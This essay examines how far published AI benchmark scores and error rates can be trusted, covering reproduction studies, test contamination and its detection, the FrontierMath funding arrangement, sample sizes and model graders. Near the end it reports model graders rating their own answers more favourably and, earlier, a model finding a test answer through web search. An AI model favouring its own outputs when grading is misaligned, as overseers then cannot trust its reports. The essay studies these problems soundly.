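People remember the Tamiflu and Study 329 reanalyses because they challenged accepted conclusions, so we cannot tell from them how often reanalysis does that. In *Data sharing and reanalysis of randomized controlled trials in leading biomedical journals*, Naudet, Sakarovitch and colleagues (2018) looked for every randomised trial submitted to the *BMJ* or *PLOS Medicine* after those journals made data sharing a condition of publication. They found 37 and asked for the data behind each one.

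They got usable data for 17 trials (46%), well short of the 80% they had set as acceptable. Nine research teams stopped replying or never replied, and six refused. Two trials came from a team that wanted £607 to prepare the files. Nobody gave patients' privacy as a reason for refusing.

Naudet and colleagues fully reproduced the main results of 14 of the 17 trials they could check. One article did not describe its method clearly enough to repeat, and the other two contained errors that did not change their conclusions. In one of those two, a trial of brief therapy for people who had attempted suicide, the original analysis had ignored that the same patient could contribute several measurements. Correcting this left the estimated reduction in further attempts at 83%, with a slightly wider margin of error.

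The study mostly reran the original analyses on data that the original teams had already cleaned and coded. Naudet and colleagues point out that this left little chance of reaching a different conclusion, and they contrast their method with the reanalysis of Study 329, which went back to the case report forms. Researchers who are confident in their results may also be more willing to share data. Only four of the 37 trials had company funding, so the study provides little evidence about company-funded research, the closest medical equivalent of a developer's test of its own model.

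Other journals make this kind of checking harder. *Evaluation of Data Sharing* (Danchev, Min and colleagues, 2021) examined 487 trials in three leading medical journals. In the articles on 334 of them, the researchers said they would share data, but only two sets of patient data were publicly available on a journal's website. *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* (Bergeat, Lombard and colleagues, 2022) looked at ten surgical journals and found no link between the medical editors' policy on data sharing and how much data researchers shared. An AI developer's promise to share its evaluation data "on request" deserves similar caution until someone has tested it by requesting the data.

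### The drug regulator's check

The FDA checks a company's analysis against the raw data, and its inspectors also visit some of the clinics and hospitals that took part in a trial to compare the submitted data with the original records. These visits can expose invented or wrongly copied data, which rerunning the analysis would just reproduce. A company that expects this scrutiny has a strong reason to get its figures right, which may partly explain why Cochrane found that sponsored trials did at least as well as others on most standard checks.

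But the FDA doesn't control what journals publish, so a company can give the regulator one account of a trial and doctors another. Turner and colleagues found 11 articles of this kind on older antidepressants, and there may be a more recent case. In *The FDA considered the key Auvelity trial negative* (2026), the psychiatrist Kevin Kennedy reports that the agency judged a central trial of the antidepressant Auvelity negative and that a leading psychiatry journal published it as a clear success. The FDA approved the drug anyway. Kennedy spent more than 200 hours on FDA documents, trial documents and legal filings to show the discrepancy, which suggests that a regulator's check does little to help readers who don't know about it.

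### Repeating the study with new patients

Even a perfect audit of a trial can't establish that the next trial will have the same result. Fluoxetine (Prozac) for depressed children and adolescents is a possible example. Major guidelines recommend it as a first choice, and large reviews in 2016 and 2020 found it was the only antidepressant with a statistically significant advantage over a placebo in this age group. Martin Plöderl's *Necessary but still unacknowledged lessons from pediatric fluoxetine trials* argues that this advantage shrank as later trials came in, and that the drug is clinically equivalent to a placebo. The paper discusses several possible causes, including sponsorship bias, outcome switching and patients guessing which treatment they were getting.

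Plöderl is arguing against the guidelines, and other specialists may interpret the same trials differently. But if he is right, an outsider could have rerun each early trial, obtained exactly the published figures and still overrated the drug.

### Epoch AI's comparison of developers' scores

The best evidence that AI developers' published scores are usually reproducible comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests of leading models. It used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 very difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. For each of eight developers, Epoch compared its own score for the highest-scoring model it had tested with the published score. The last column, calculated from Epoch's standard errors, shows how large the difference had to be to be statistically significant under Epoch's method.

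| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Difference (points) | Difference needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 6.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 5.5 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 5.1 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 5.3 |
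| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 5.3 |

None of the differences was significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. It also found no evidence that developers were inflating their scores by asking each question many times and submitting the most common answer.

These results rule out large exaggerations better than small ones. Mistral had not published a GPQA score, so Epoch used one from another tester that Mistral had endorsed. Of the seven scores that developers published, six were higher than Epoch's, and the average difference across all seven was 1.1 points. Seven coin tosses would produce at least six heads about 6% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a slight upward bias. Epoch's margins of error are also probably too wide, because they seem to reflect mainly the chance involved in which questions are in the test, and Epoch and the developers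 used the same questions.

A small difference in accuracy can matter in a claim about errors. GPT-5 got 14.3% of the questions wrong by OpenAI's count and 15.5% by Epoch's. If two different models had these error rates, the developer of the better one could advertise 8% fewer errors than its rival.

The comparison included only one model from each developer, so it left out a clear exception. Anthropic reported a GPQA score of 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI ran the test 16 times and got an average of 55%, plus or minus three points.

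Epoch AI attributed the gap to differences in how the two organisations ran the test, but could not identify the exact cause because testers often don't publish their settings. Its *Why benchmarking is hard* shows how much these settings can vary even in a multiple-choice test. OpenAI's script for its gpt-oss models gives the model no general instructions and sets the temperature, which controls how random the replies are, to 1.0. Another widely available program tells the model that it is a helpful assistant and sets the temperature to 0.5. The two programs also word the request differently.

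Sometimes the third party tests a different version of the model from the one the developer tested. In December 2024, OpenAI said that its o3 model could solve more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test that Epoch created. Epoch got a lower score when it tested the version released the following April. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, OpenAI's figure probably came from a version with more computing power. OpenAI had disclosed that it used "aggressive test-time compute settings" when it announced the result, but a customer who bought o3 because of that score would have got a weaker system.

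Epoch's eight models are all general models, and most specialised products are harder to check. GPQA has an answer key, so grading it doesn't require anyone to judge whether a paragraph of legal reasoning is misleading. Epoch can also send questions to general models automatically, whereas the Stanford team had to test the legal products by hand. A reproducible score can still be misleading if the questions were in the model's training data.

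### What open test code makes possible

If a tester releases its questions, answer key and software, outsiders can confirm the score. They can also change the prompt, give a rival model the same documents or count refusals as errors. If they replace the questions and keep everything else the same, they are replicating the test rather than rerunning it.

Open code is particularly useful when a developer dismisses a bad result by saying the product has since improved. Anyone with access to the new version can check this by running the old test on it. The tester should also rerun the old version, if it is still available, because a change in the grading model or the settings could raise the score even if the product has not improved.

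Medical and legal tests often depend on material that the tester can't release. *MIMIC-Ext-MIMIC-CXR-VQA* (Bae, Kyung and colleagues, 2024) offers a large set of questions about chest X-rays, but only to users whose credentials the host website has approved. This still allows independent checking, but by fewer people. Even with Microsoft's code for MAI-DxO, outsiders would need the right to use the journal cases to repeat the part of the test based on them. Repeating Thomson Reuters' comparison of legal models would require access to Westlaw's library as well as the code.

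A developer in this position can still publish its prompts, settings and grading rules, along with as many of the model's graded answers as confidentiality and copyright allow. Outsiders could then regrade those answers, even after the developer had withdrawn the model. But they could not tell whether the developer had picked a flattering sample unless it had chosen the answers at random and someone else had watched it do so.

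## Can a benchmark score be trusted if the model may have seen the questions?

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. A model that has memorised the questions will do well every time anyone runs the test, so reproducing a developer's score doesn't rule out contamination. Outsiders who rerun a developer's test usually get about the same score, as Epoch AI found for general models. They can rarely prove or rule out contamination, because most developers keep their training data secret. In two recent studies of medical exams, scores depended much more on the format of the questions than on any memorisation the researchers could detect.

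### How test questions reach a model

Even slight contamination can produce a difference worth advertising. Suppose a model would get a share *e* of a test's questions wrong, but has memorised the answers to a randomly chosen share *s* of them. Its measured error rate is

(1 − *s*) × *e*

so its errors appear to fall by exactly *s*, whatever *e* is. If a model has memorised one question in ten, its developer can advertise "10% fewer errors" than an otherwise identical model.

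The simplest way for a model to see the questions is through copies in its training data. Developers train language models on text from the web, where researchers post benchmarks with the answers attached. Students and revision companies also copy exam questions into forums and question banks, so a developer that removes the original file may still train on the copies. Reworded questions can inflate scores as much as exact copies. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites an experiment in which training on rephrased test questions raised a fairly small model's scores to the level of GPT-4's.

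Test questions can influence a model even if the developer never collects them as training data. Developers often use one model to write practice questions for another, and the first model may reproduce parts of a test it has memorised. A developer can also run the test repeatedly during development and keep whatever changes raise the score. This fits the product to the questions even though the model never trains on them, much like the company that reported the best of ten variants.

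In specialised fields, test writers also often take their questions from published documents. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private genetics test built from published case reports. Even if nobody leaks the test, a model trained on those reports may recall the diagnoses. Legal tests have the same weakness because courts publish their decisions. Microsoft's test of MAI-DxO had it too, for the cases that came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

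These fields also rely on a few public exams. Developers of medical models commonly report scores on MedQA, which comes from the US medical licensing exam; MedMCQA, which comes from Indian entrance exams; and PubMedQA, which asks whether a research abstract supports a conclusion. All three have been public since 2022 or earlier. MedQA and MedMCQA also include separate training questions. Many developers legitimately use these, but training on them teaches a model the style of the exam as well as the medicine.

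Finally, a model with web access may find answers during the test. Whether that matters depends on what the developer claims. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved one problem in that mathematics benchmark apparently by finding a 2011 paper that the problem's author did not know about. Epoch allows models to look up mathematics papers, and a legal research tool is also supposed to look things up. But if the tool finds the test's answer key, its score is not evidence that it can do legal research.

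### Five ways to look for contamination

The oldest way to check whether a model has seen the questions is to search its training data for overlapping text. The tester cuts each question into short runs of words, perhaps 13 at a time, and looks for the same runs in the data. Usually only the developer can do this, because others don't have access to the training data. The search also misses reworded questions, and stock phrases such as "which of the following is the most likely diagnosis" cause false alarms.

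Likelihood tests use the probabilities that a language model assigns to each token (a word or part of a word) in a text. If the model has memorised a question, few of the question's tokens should have a very low probability. One test, Min-K% Prob, therefore averages the log probabilities of only the least likely tokens and treats a high average as a sign of memorisation. Another test compares the probability of the whole benchmark in its published order with its probability in shuffled orders. If the model was not trained on the benchmark file, the published order should be no more likely than any other, and the chance of it scoring higher than 99 random shuffles is 1 in 100.

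Many commercial services do not reveal these probabilities. The tests also work badly when contamination happens during reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the developer rewards a model for good answers instead of training it to predict text. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) found that existing methods detected such contamination little better than guessing, and proposed a better detector. A developer's clean result on an older test therefore means little if its model went through this kind of training.

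A tester can also hide part of a question and ask the model to supply it. In guided completion, the tester gives the model the first half of a question, once with the benchmark's name and once without. If the name brings the reply closer to the real wording, the model has probably seen the benchmark. Another version hides one of the wrong answers. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) cites a study in which GPT-4 reproduced the hidden answer exactly 57% of the time on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark. These methods need only the model's replies, so they work on closed models. However, a model can sometimes infer the missing text, and a model that can't recite a question may still remember the answer.

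The fourth method is to alter the questions, for example by changing names and numbers or adding an irrelevant detail. A lower score suggests that the model relied on familiar wording, unless the changes also made the questions harder. Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing the alterations before scoring, checking that they still test the same skill, and publishing both scores with margins of error.

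The last method is to write a new test to the same specification, which gives the most direct answer if the two tests are equally hard. Giving both tests to people who have seen neither can help to check this. If doctors average 75% on both and a model falls from 90% to 80%, the old test probably overstated the model's ability.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a partial version of this method. The company acknowledged concerns that Astra's exposure to old software vulnerabilities had affected its security results, so it built another test using vulnerabilities from the previous three months. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new test. This supports the claim that Astra is the better of the two, but it does not show how much exposure had raised either model's score on the old test.

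### Medical exams without the answer choices

Nananukul and Kejriwal tested 14 models on 3,076 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and MedBullets, a bank of practice cases for the American licensing exam. Twelve were general models, and the other two were sizes of Google's medical model, MedGemma. There were three settings:

1. The model saw the question and its answer choices, as in the exam.
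2. It saw the question alone and wrote its own answer. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, compared the answer with the official one.
3. It saw only the choices and tried to reconstruct the question. Claude Sonnet 5 decided whether the result tested the same thing as the original.

When given the answer choices, the best models scored 94.7% on MedQA, above the 87% that the researchers used as the standard for human experts. The second and third settings left out PubMedQA, whose answers are always yes, no or maybe. The main comparison also left out two models added to study the effect of size, leaving 12 models and 2,576 questions. The mean score fell from 82.3% with the choices to 50.9% without them. The table shows some individual results.

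| Model | With choices | Without choices | Fall (points) | Questions reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.8% | 65.9% | 23.9 | 25.9% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 89.6% | 60.7% | 28.9 | 26.8% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 84.9% | 57.1% | 27.8 | 20.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 83.3% | 46.5% | 36.8 | 13.8% |
| MedGemma 27B | 86.1% | 48.5% | 37.6 | 17.9% |
| MedGemma 4B | 78.8% | 38.8% | 40.0 | 15.5% |

The drop in scores after the answer choices were removed is not proof that the models had memorised the exams. A model that had memorised an answer could still recall it without the choices, unless it remembered only the letter. The models that reconstructed the most questions also tended to have the smallest drops in score.

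The reconstructions look more suspicious, since the strongest models rebuilt about one question in four. Yet with the choices visible, models still averaged 81.0% on the questions they could not reconstruct, compared with 88.4% on those they could. Even if every reconstructed question had been memorised, excluding them all would lower the mean score by only 1.3 points. That is still enough to matter in an advertisement, because an error rate of 17.7% instead of 19.0% means 7% fewer errors.

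Much of the gap between 81.0% and 88.4% is probably due to question difficulty, since models are more likely both to answer and to reconstruct easier questions. When Nananukul and Kejriwal compared models on the same question, they no longer found a significant link between reconstructing it and answering it correctly.

They also looked for direct signs of memorization. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed 120 successful reconstructions twice, and both runs classified the same 107 as inferable from the answer choices and ordinary textbook knowledge. Neither run found a distinctive detail from the original question. This check is fairly weak, because the models had been told to write a short question without inventing patient details. Guided completion on 180 questions was a better check. Naming the benchmark made almost no difference to how closely the replies matched the original text, and only 10 of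 2,160 replies were nearly word for word. So there is little sign that the models could recite these exams, although they may have learned from reworded copies.

### What the answer choices contribute

If memory doesn't explain most of the 31-point fall, the question format probably does. Blind guessing can account for only about six points, since a model that knew 76% of the answers and guessed the rest from four choices would score 82%. Models can also rule out implausible choices, or recognise an answer they would not have produced themselves.

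However, the open version was harder for reasons that have little to do with medical knowledge. The researchers kept all 2,576 questions, including "In mandibular primary second molar the true statement is", which nobody could answer as intended without the list of options. No people took the open version, so we can't tell how far doctors' scores would have fallen.

The models may also have written out less reasoning in the open version. In the study's cost table, MedGemma 27B's prompts and replies together averaged about 1,600 tokens per question with the choices and about 180 without them. Most of those 180 would have been the question itself. GPT-5.6 Luna, which lost the fewest points, averaged about 490.

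Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medical training makes a model more dependent on the answer choices. The evidence is thin: it comes from two sizes of one product, and on MedBullets alone the smaller model's score fell by close to the average amount. But the practical warning is sound, because a doctor with a question about a patient can rarely give the model four possible answers. With the choices, MedGemma 27B made 8% fewer errors than Mistral Large 3, but without them it made 20% more.

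### Memorised practice questions

Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested memory more directly in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine Prevalence Characteristics and Implications*, because they knew what some of the models had trained on. They removed answer options from MedQA training questions and asked models to restore them. Med-Llama-3, a medical model they had trained on those questions, restored about 15% exactly. Llama 3 restored 6.45%, and an older model whose public fine-tuning data did not include the benchmark restored 2.8%.

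The training also improved accuracy on separate questions. Another medical model, Meditron-7B, rose from 27% to 47% on the MedQA test set. Guessing would get 25%, so part of the gain may have come from learning how to answer such questions at all. A model can therefore memorise its practice questions and still learn something that carries over to new ones. The developer only has to make sure that the test questions are different.

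Memorised text is also hard to remove. Li and colleagues compared the passages that Meditron-7B could recite before and after training on exam questions, and found that up to 87% overlapped. A company that builds a legal or medical product on someone else's model may therefore inherit that model's contamination. It can check its own training data and still not know whether the original developer trained on the test questions.

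### Altered Polish exams

In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) altered about 26,000 questions from exams for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory diagnosticians. Some versions required a model to list every correct statement or answer instead of choosing a ready-made combination. Others replaced the right answer with "None of the answers is correct", and a separate group had no answer choices.

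Excluding open-ended questions, the best of the 21 models, Qwen3.5-122B, scored 77% on the original questions and 47% on the altered ones. Part of this drop is because the altered questions are harder. A random guess has a one in five chance of picking the single correct option from five, but a much smaller chance of picking exactly the right set of options. Altering questions can also raise a model's score. MediPhi, a medical model, did better on the altered Polish exams because it tended to choose "None of the answers is correct".

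The study also tested both MedGemma 27B and Gemma 3, the general model that Google built it from. MedGemma scored slightly higher than Gemma on the original questions (60.8% to 60.0%) but lower on the altered ones (14.1% to 19.9%). Medical training may have made MedGemma worse at following unfamiliar instructions rather than worse at medicine, but either way its small lead disappeared when the format changed.

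Lasik and colleagues then estimated contamination with a quiz that shows a model an original question among reworded copies and counts how often it picks the original. They tried this on six models, using exams from 2015, 2020 and 2026. The estimates ranged from about 3% to 27% and did not match the falls in performance. MedGemma 27B had some of the lowest estimates, yet its performance fell the most of any model on the English versions of the exams.

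The estimates were also no lower overall for the 2026 exams, which casts doubt on the method. Google released MedGemma 27B in May 2025, but the quiz suggested that the model had seen 5% to 10% of the 2026 questions. Either the examiners had reused old questions or the quiz gives false alarms at about that rate. The quiz measured only whether a model had seen the questions, not the answers. The study is good evidence that format affects scores, but it can't establish that contamination was low.

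Both studies used a model to grade the open answers, and the Polish one suggests that such grades can be too generous. In that study, medical experts accepted 220 of 743 answers, whereas the grading model accepted 270. Nananukul and Kejriwal's expert, a vet, agreed with 49 of 50 verdicts from their grading model, but saw each verdict and the reason for it before judging. People are more likely to agree with a verdict when they have just read a plausible explanation for it.

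### Which remedies work?

A held-out test prevents a model from training on the questions because the tester keeps them from the developer and the public. Angulo and colleagues point out that this rules out only one way a model can be prepared for the test. The model may still have been trained on the case report behind a question, or on thousands of similar questions. A private test also becomes less private with use, because testing a model on the developer's servers sends the questions to the developer.

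Held-out tests help only if researchers use them. The answers to MedMCQA's official test are private, so researchers have to submit their model's answers to a leaderboard for scoring. Nananukul and Kejriwal instead used a public set of MedMCQA questions, which let them compare their results with those of an earlier study that had used the same set.

One recommendation is to combine a private question set with new questions on a fixed schedule. Replacing questions limits the damage from leaks, but it makes scores from different dates harder to compare, because a lower score may just mean the new questions are harder. The tester can keep some old questions in each edition to measure the change in difficulty, though those are the most likely to have leaked. Writing good questions also takes experts' time, which is expensive in medicine and law.

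Questions written after a model's training cutoff, the date of its latest training data, cannot have been in that data. If the developer publishes the cutoff date, this is the easiest safeguard for an outsider to check. It works best when the facts are also new, because a new question about a well-known disease may closely resemble many old ones. A question about last month's court ruling avoids this problem and tests whether a legal product is up to date. The safeguard doesn't last long, because the next model may have been trained on the questions, and it offers no protection against a model that can search the web.

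Unpublished case records make a test more like the work the product will do, but using them can expose private information. Li and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3 on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System. The training raised the model's diagnostic accuracy on other patients from 48.6% to 54.8%, but its replies also reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected information, such as names and dates. A hospital therefore has good reason to keep its test records on its own computers, and outsiders may have to run the model there. Results on patients from the same hospital are also weak evidence of how a product would perform elsewhere.

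These measures cover different routes, so testers need to disclose which routes they have addressed. Angulo and colleagues examined 41 documents that reported evaluations and found that none addressed every route in their scheme. Their two coders often disagreed on how to classify the documents, so the detailed counts are unreliable, but the general finding is plausible.

### OpenAI and the FrontierMath problems

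A private test gives whoever controls it an advantage. Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 and kept most of the problems unpublished. OpenAI announced o3's score on it the next month, and soon afterward the public learned that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes Epoch's agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems, and could see nearly all of them and their solutions. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that an AI company was paying for them, although the agreement allowed Epoch to tell them.

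Epoch explained that good problems are expensive and that it had approached several funders. Its associate director, replying to the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately but said Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had run its own test on held-out problems.

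OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions for the 50 problems in the planned test. The economist Paul Romer objected to this in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, and complained that Epoch's staff had given inconsistent accounts of whether the held-out set already existed. His objection about the questions is strong, because a company that has them can hire mathematicians to solve them, or train its model on similar problems, without seeing the official solutions.

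Later results give little sign that OpenAI's access to the problems raised its scores. By the time it tested GPT-5.4 Pro, Epoch was withholding from OpenAI 20 of the 48 problems in Tier 4, the hardest tier.

| GPT-5.4 Pro's score | Solutions available to OpenAI | Solutions held out |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

The two differences point in opposite directions, and neither was statistically significant. But the held-out sets are small. In Tiers 1–3, the margin of error on the ten-point difference is about 15 points either way, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate advantage. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, five of them in the held-out set, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

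In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on Tier 4. By then the private part of that tier had 41 problems, so Astra could have missed only one. Access to some of the solutions cannot explain this score, because Astra must also have solved nearly all the problems Epoch had held out.

Keeping a test secret also means that few people can spot its mistakes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that a revision in June 2026 dealt with errors in 42% of the problems across all tiers. Public tests have errors too. When Nananukul and Kejriwal had a model review the 107 exam questions that all 12 of their main models got wrong, the reviewing model found fault with the official answers to 65. But they could publish the disputed questions for doctors to check, which the owner of a private test can't do without revealing them.

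Companies that test specialised products face the same conflict, because experts in the field often work for the vendors. Artificial Analysis built its current legal benchmark with Harvey, whose product competes in that market. Before relying on a score, a law firm should ask who owns the questions, which vendors have seen them or the answers, and whether a vendor can stop the tester from publishing a result. If one vendor has had access, the tester can report scores separately for questions that no vendor has seen.

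## How large and how careful must a test be to support an error rate?

Even if a model has never seen the test questions, its score can mislead if the test is too small or the grading is poor. Measuring rare errors or small differences between products requires very large tests. A hypothetical example is a tool that, like many current products, drafts a clinical note from a recording of a consultation. A note counts as wrong if it contains at least one mistake the doctor would have to correct.

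### When reviewers find no errors

Suppose doctors review 300 of the tool's notes and find nothing wrong. The tool may still make errors, because one that gets 1% of notes wrong would produce a clean batch of 300 about one time in 20. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent notes are all correct is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a test of *n* cases finds no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is the rate at which the chance of finding none would be 5%. This bound is about 3/*n*, because a batch expected to contain three errors has a 5% chance of containing none. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

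One hospital software company has advertised a rate of fewer than 1 severe error in 100,000 notes. To support that claim with 95% confidence, reviewers would need to check about 300,000 notes and find no severe errors. At three minutes a note, that would take 15,000 hours, or more than seven years for one full-time reviewer. If they found one error, they would need about 474,000 notes, because at a rate of 1 in 100,000 a sample that size would contain 4.74 errors on average, and the chance of finding no more than one would be 5%. If they found two, they would need about 630,000.

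These figures hold only if reviewers notice every error. If they notice only 80%, supporting the same error rate takes a clean result on 375,000 notes instead of 300,000. The company also has to set the number of notes in advance. If it can restart the count after each error, it will eventually get a clean run, which is another way of picking the best of several results.

### Showing that one version beats another

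Now suppose the developer wants to show that an upgrade has cut the tool's error rate from 3% to 2%. The number of notes it needs from each version is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference when none exists to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The answer is about 3,800 notes per version. With only 200 notes from each, there is about a one in five chance that the better version would make more errors than the worse one. Smaller improvements quickly become expensive to prove, and a fall from 3% to 2.5% needs about 16,800 notes per version.

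Testing both versions on the same recordings usually takes fewer. Some consultations are hard for any system, perhaps because two people talk at once, and when both versions fail on them the failures cancel out. If *b* is the share of consultations that only the old version gets wrong and *c* is the share that only the new one gets wrong, the number of recordings needed is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²] ÷ (*b* − *c*)²

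If both versions fail on the same 1% of consultations, *b* is 2% and *c* is 1%, and about 2,350 recordings are enough. If the old version also makes every error that the new one makes, about 780 are enough. If the errors overlap only by chance, the number of recordings needed does not fall.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this paired comparison whenever two models answer the same questions. If the models' answers vary between attempts, collecting several answers to each question lets the test detect smaller differences. For a test of 198 questions, under the paper's assumptions about their difficulty, collecting ten answers to each question instead of one reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 percentage points to 7.5. Collecting still more answers would help little, because the test would still have only 198 questions.

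### What an imperfect grader does to the result

The calculations so far assume perfect grading. Suppose instead that the grader catches 80% of wrong notes and flags 5% of sound ones, and that the upgrade cut the true error rate from 4% to 2%.

| Per 1,000 notes | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong notes | 40 | 20 |
| Wrong notes the grader catches | 32 | 16 |
| Sound notes the grader flags | 48 | 49 |
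| Reported error rate | 8.0% | 6.5% |

The developer has halved the error rate, but the reported rate falls by only about a fifth. Three-quarters of the notes the grader flags in the new version are sound. Detecting the improvement would take about 1,140 notes per version with perfect grading and about 4,700 with this grader.

If the tester knows the share of wrong notes the grader catches (*s*) and the share of sound notes it flags (*f*), a simple formula recovers the true rate:

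true rate = (reported rate − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

For the new version, this gives (0.065 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.02, or 2%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same correction, which dates from 1978, to accuracy scores and adds a margin of error that allows for uncertainty about both the grader and the test.

When errors are rare, the corrected error rate depends heavily on the grader's false-alarm rate. The new version's true error rate is 0.7% if the grader flags 6% of sound notes, but 3.3% if it flags 4%. To measure the false-alarm rate to within one percentage point, experts would have to check about 1,800 sound notes. If they instead counted the errors in 1,800 notes themselves, their estimate would be about twice as precise as the corrected one. Experts could work more efficiently by checking every note the grader flags,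 to remove false alarms, and a random sample of the notes it passes, to estimate how many errors it missed.

### How well model graders agree with experts

Developers often use language models as graders because experts are slow and expensive. In some medical studies, these graders have agreed closely with physicians. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports that its automated grader matched the majority verdict of three physicians 94.5% of the time. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* found 93.1% agreement between its grader and physicians when judging replies to surgical patients' questions.

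Agreement has been lower in law. For *Legal Research Bench*, a test from Vals AI, Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026) had three attorneys and several models mark 341 items. GPT-5.4, the grader they chose, matched the attorneys' majority on 87.4% of them. Attorneys agreed with each other on 83.4%, so the right mark was probably unclear on some of the items where the grader disagreed with the majority. In *LexRubric* (2026), a model grader agreed with legal experts on 79.4% of items.

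A model grader can agree with human raters on most answers and still produce an error rate with a large bias. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model grader agreed with two of the study's authors on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. The two raters thought 28% of the answers were wrong, but the grader marked 38% wrong. It caught nearly all the wrong answers but also failed 15% of the sound ones, some because they lacked detail.

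As a grader in the Vals AI study, GPT-5.4 had a pass rate within two percentage points of the attorneys' because its mistakes nearly cancelled out. It caught about 83% of the items the attorneys failed and wrongly failed about 10% of those they passed. These mistakes balanced only because errors were common in the work being graded. A grader with the same rates of mistakes would report an error rate of about 12% for a tool whose true rate was 2%.

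Clinical notes are particularly hard to grade because the error is often an omission. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors in AI-drafted notes. To test whether LLM graders notice omissions, the team removed a known fact from a correct note, or added or altered one, and checked whether the grader scored the damaged note below the original. Across eight grader designs, it did so 79% to 94% of the time for added or altered facts but only 50% to 63% of the time for omissions, where guessing would get 50%.

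The grader did better when it listed the facts in the transcript and looked for each one in the note. One version of this method caught 37% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6% of complete ones. With such a grader, the correction formula divides by about 0.3, so it more than triples any mistake in the estimated false-alarm rate. The automated grader from the researchers' own company, Composo, did little better than chance on omissions.

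A grader also needs to see more than the final answer. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted errors such as skipped laboratory checks and tenfold overdoses in records of AI agents working with patient files. Graders that saw only the final answer could not detect errors that left it unchanged, and they wrongly flagged 56% of the correct runs. When they also saw the agent's actions and the data it had retrieved, they flagged only 6% to 8% of correct runs. The medical model MedGemma did worse as a grader than the general model of the same size, and it was the only grader to miss potentially dangerous overdoses.

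### When the grader treats two products differently

Changing the grader can change the score by more than the improvements most developers claim. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), three leading models graded the same answers to a set of diagnostic cases and gave average scores of 57%, 59% and 74%, while physicians gave 74%. Using a panel of models does not necessarily solve this, because the models may share a bias. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) found that all four of its model graders were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians.

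Model graders may also favour their own answers. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) checked five models for this, and four rated their own answers more favourably than unrelated models rated them. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) found that model graders generally agreed with specialists about which tool was best but ranked the others differently. GPT-5.5 strongly preferred its own answers, and its rankings tended to be the opposite of the specialists'.

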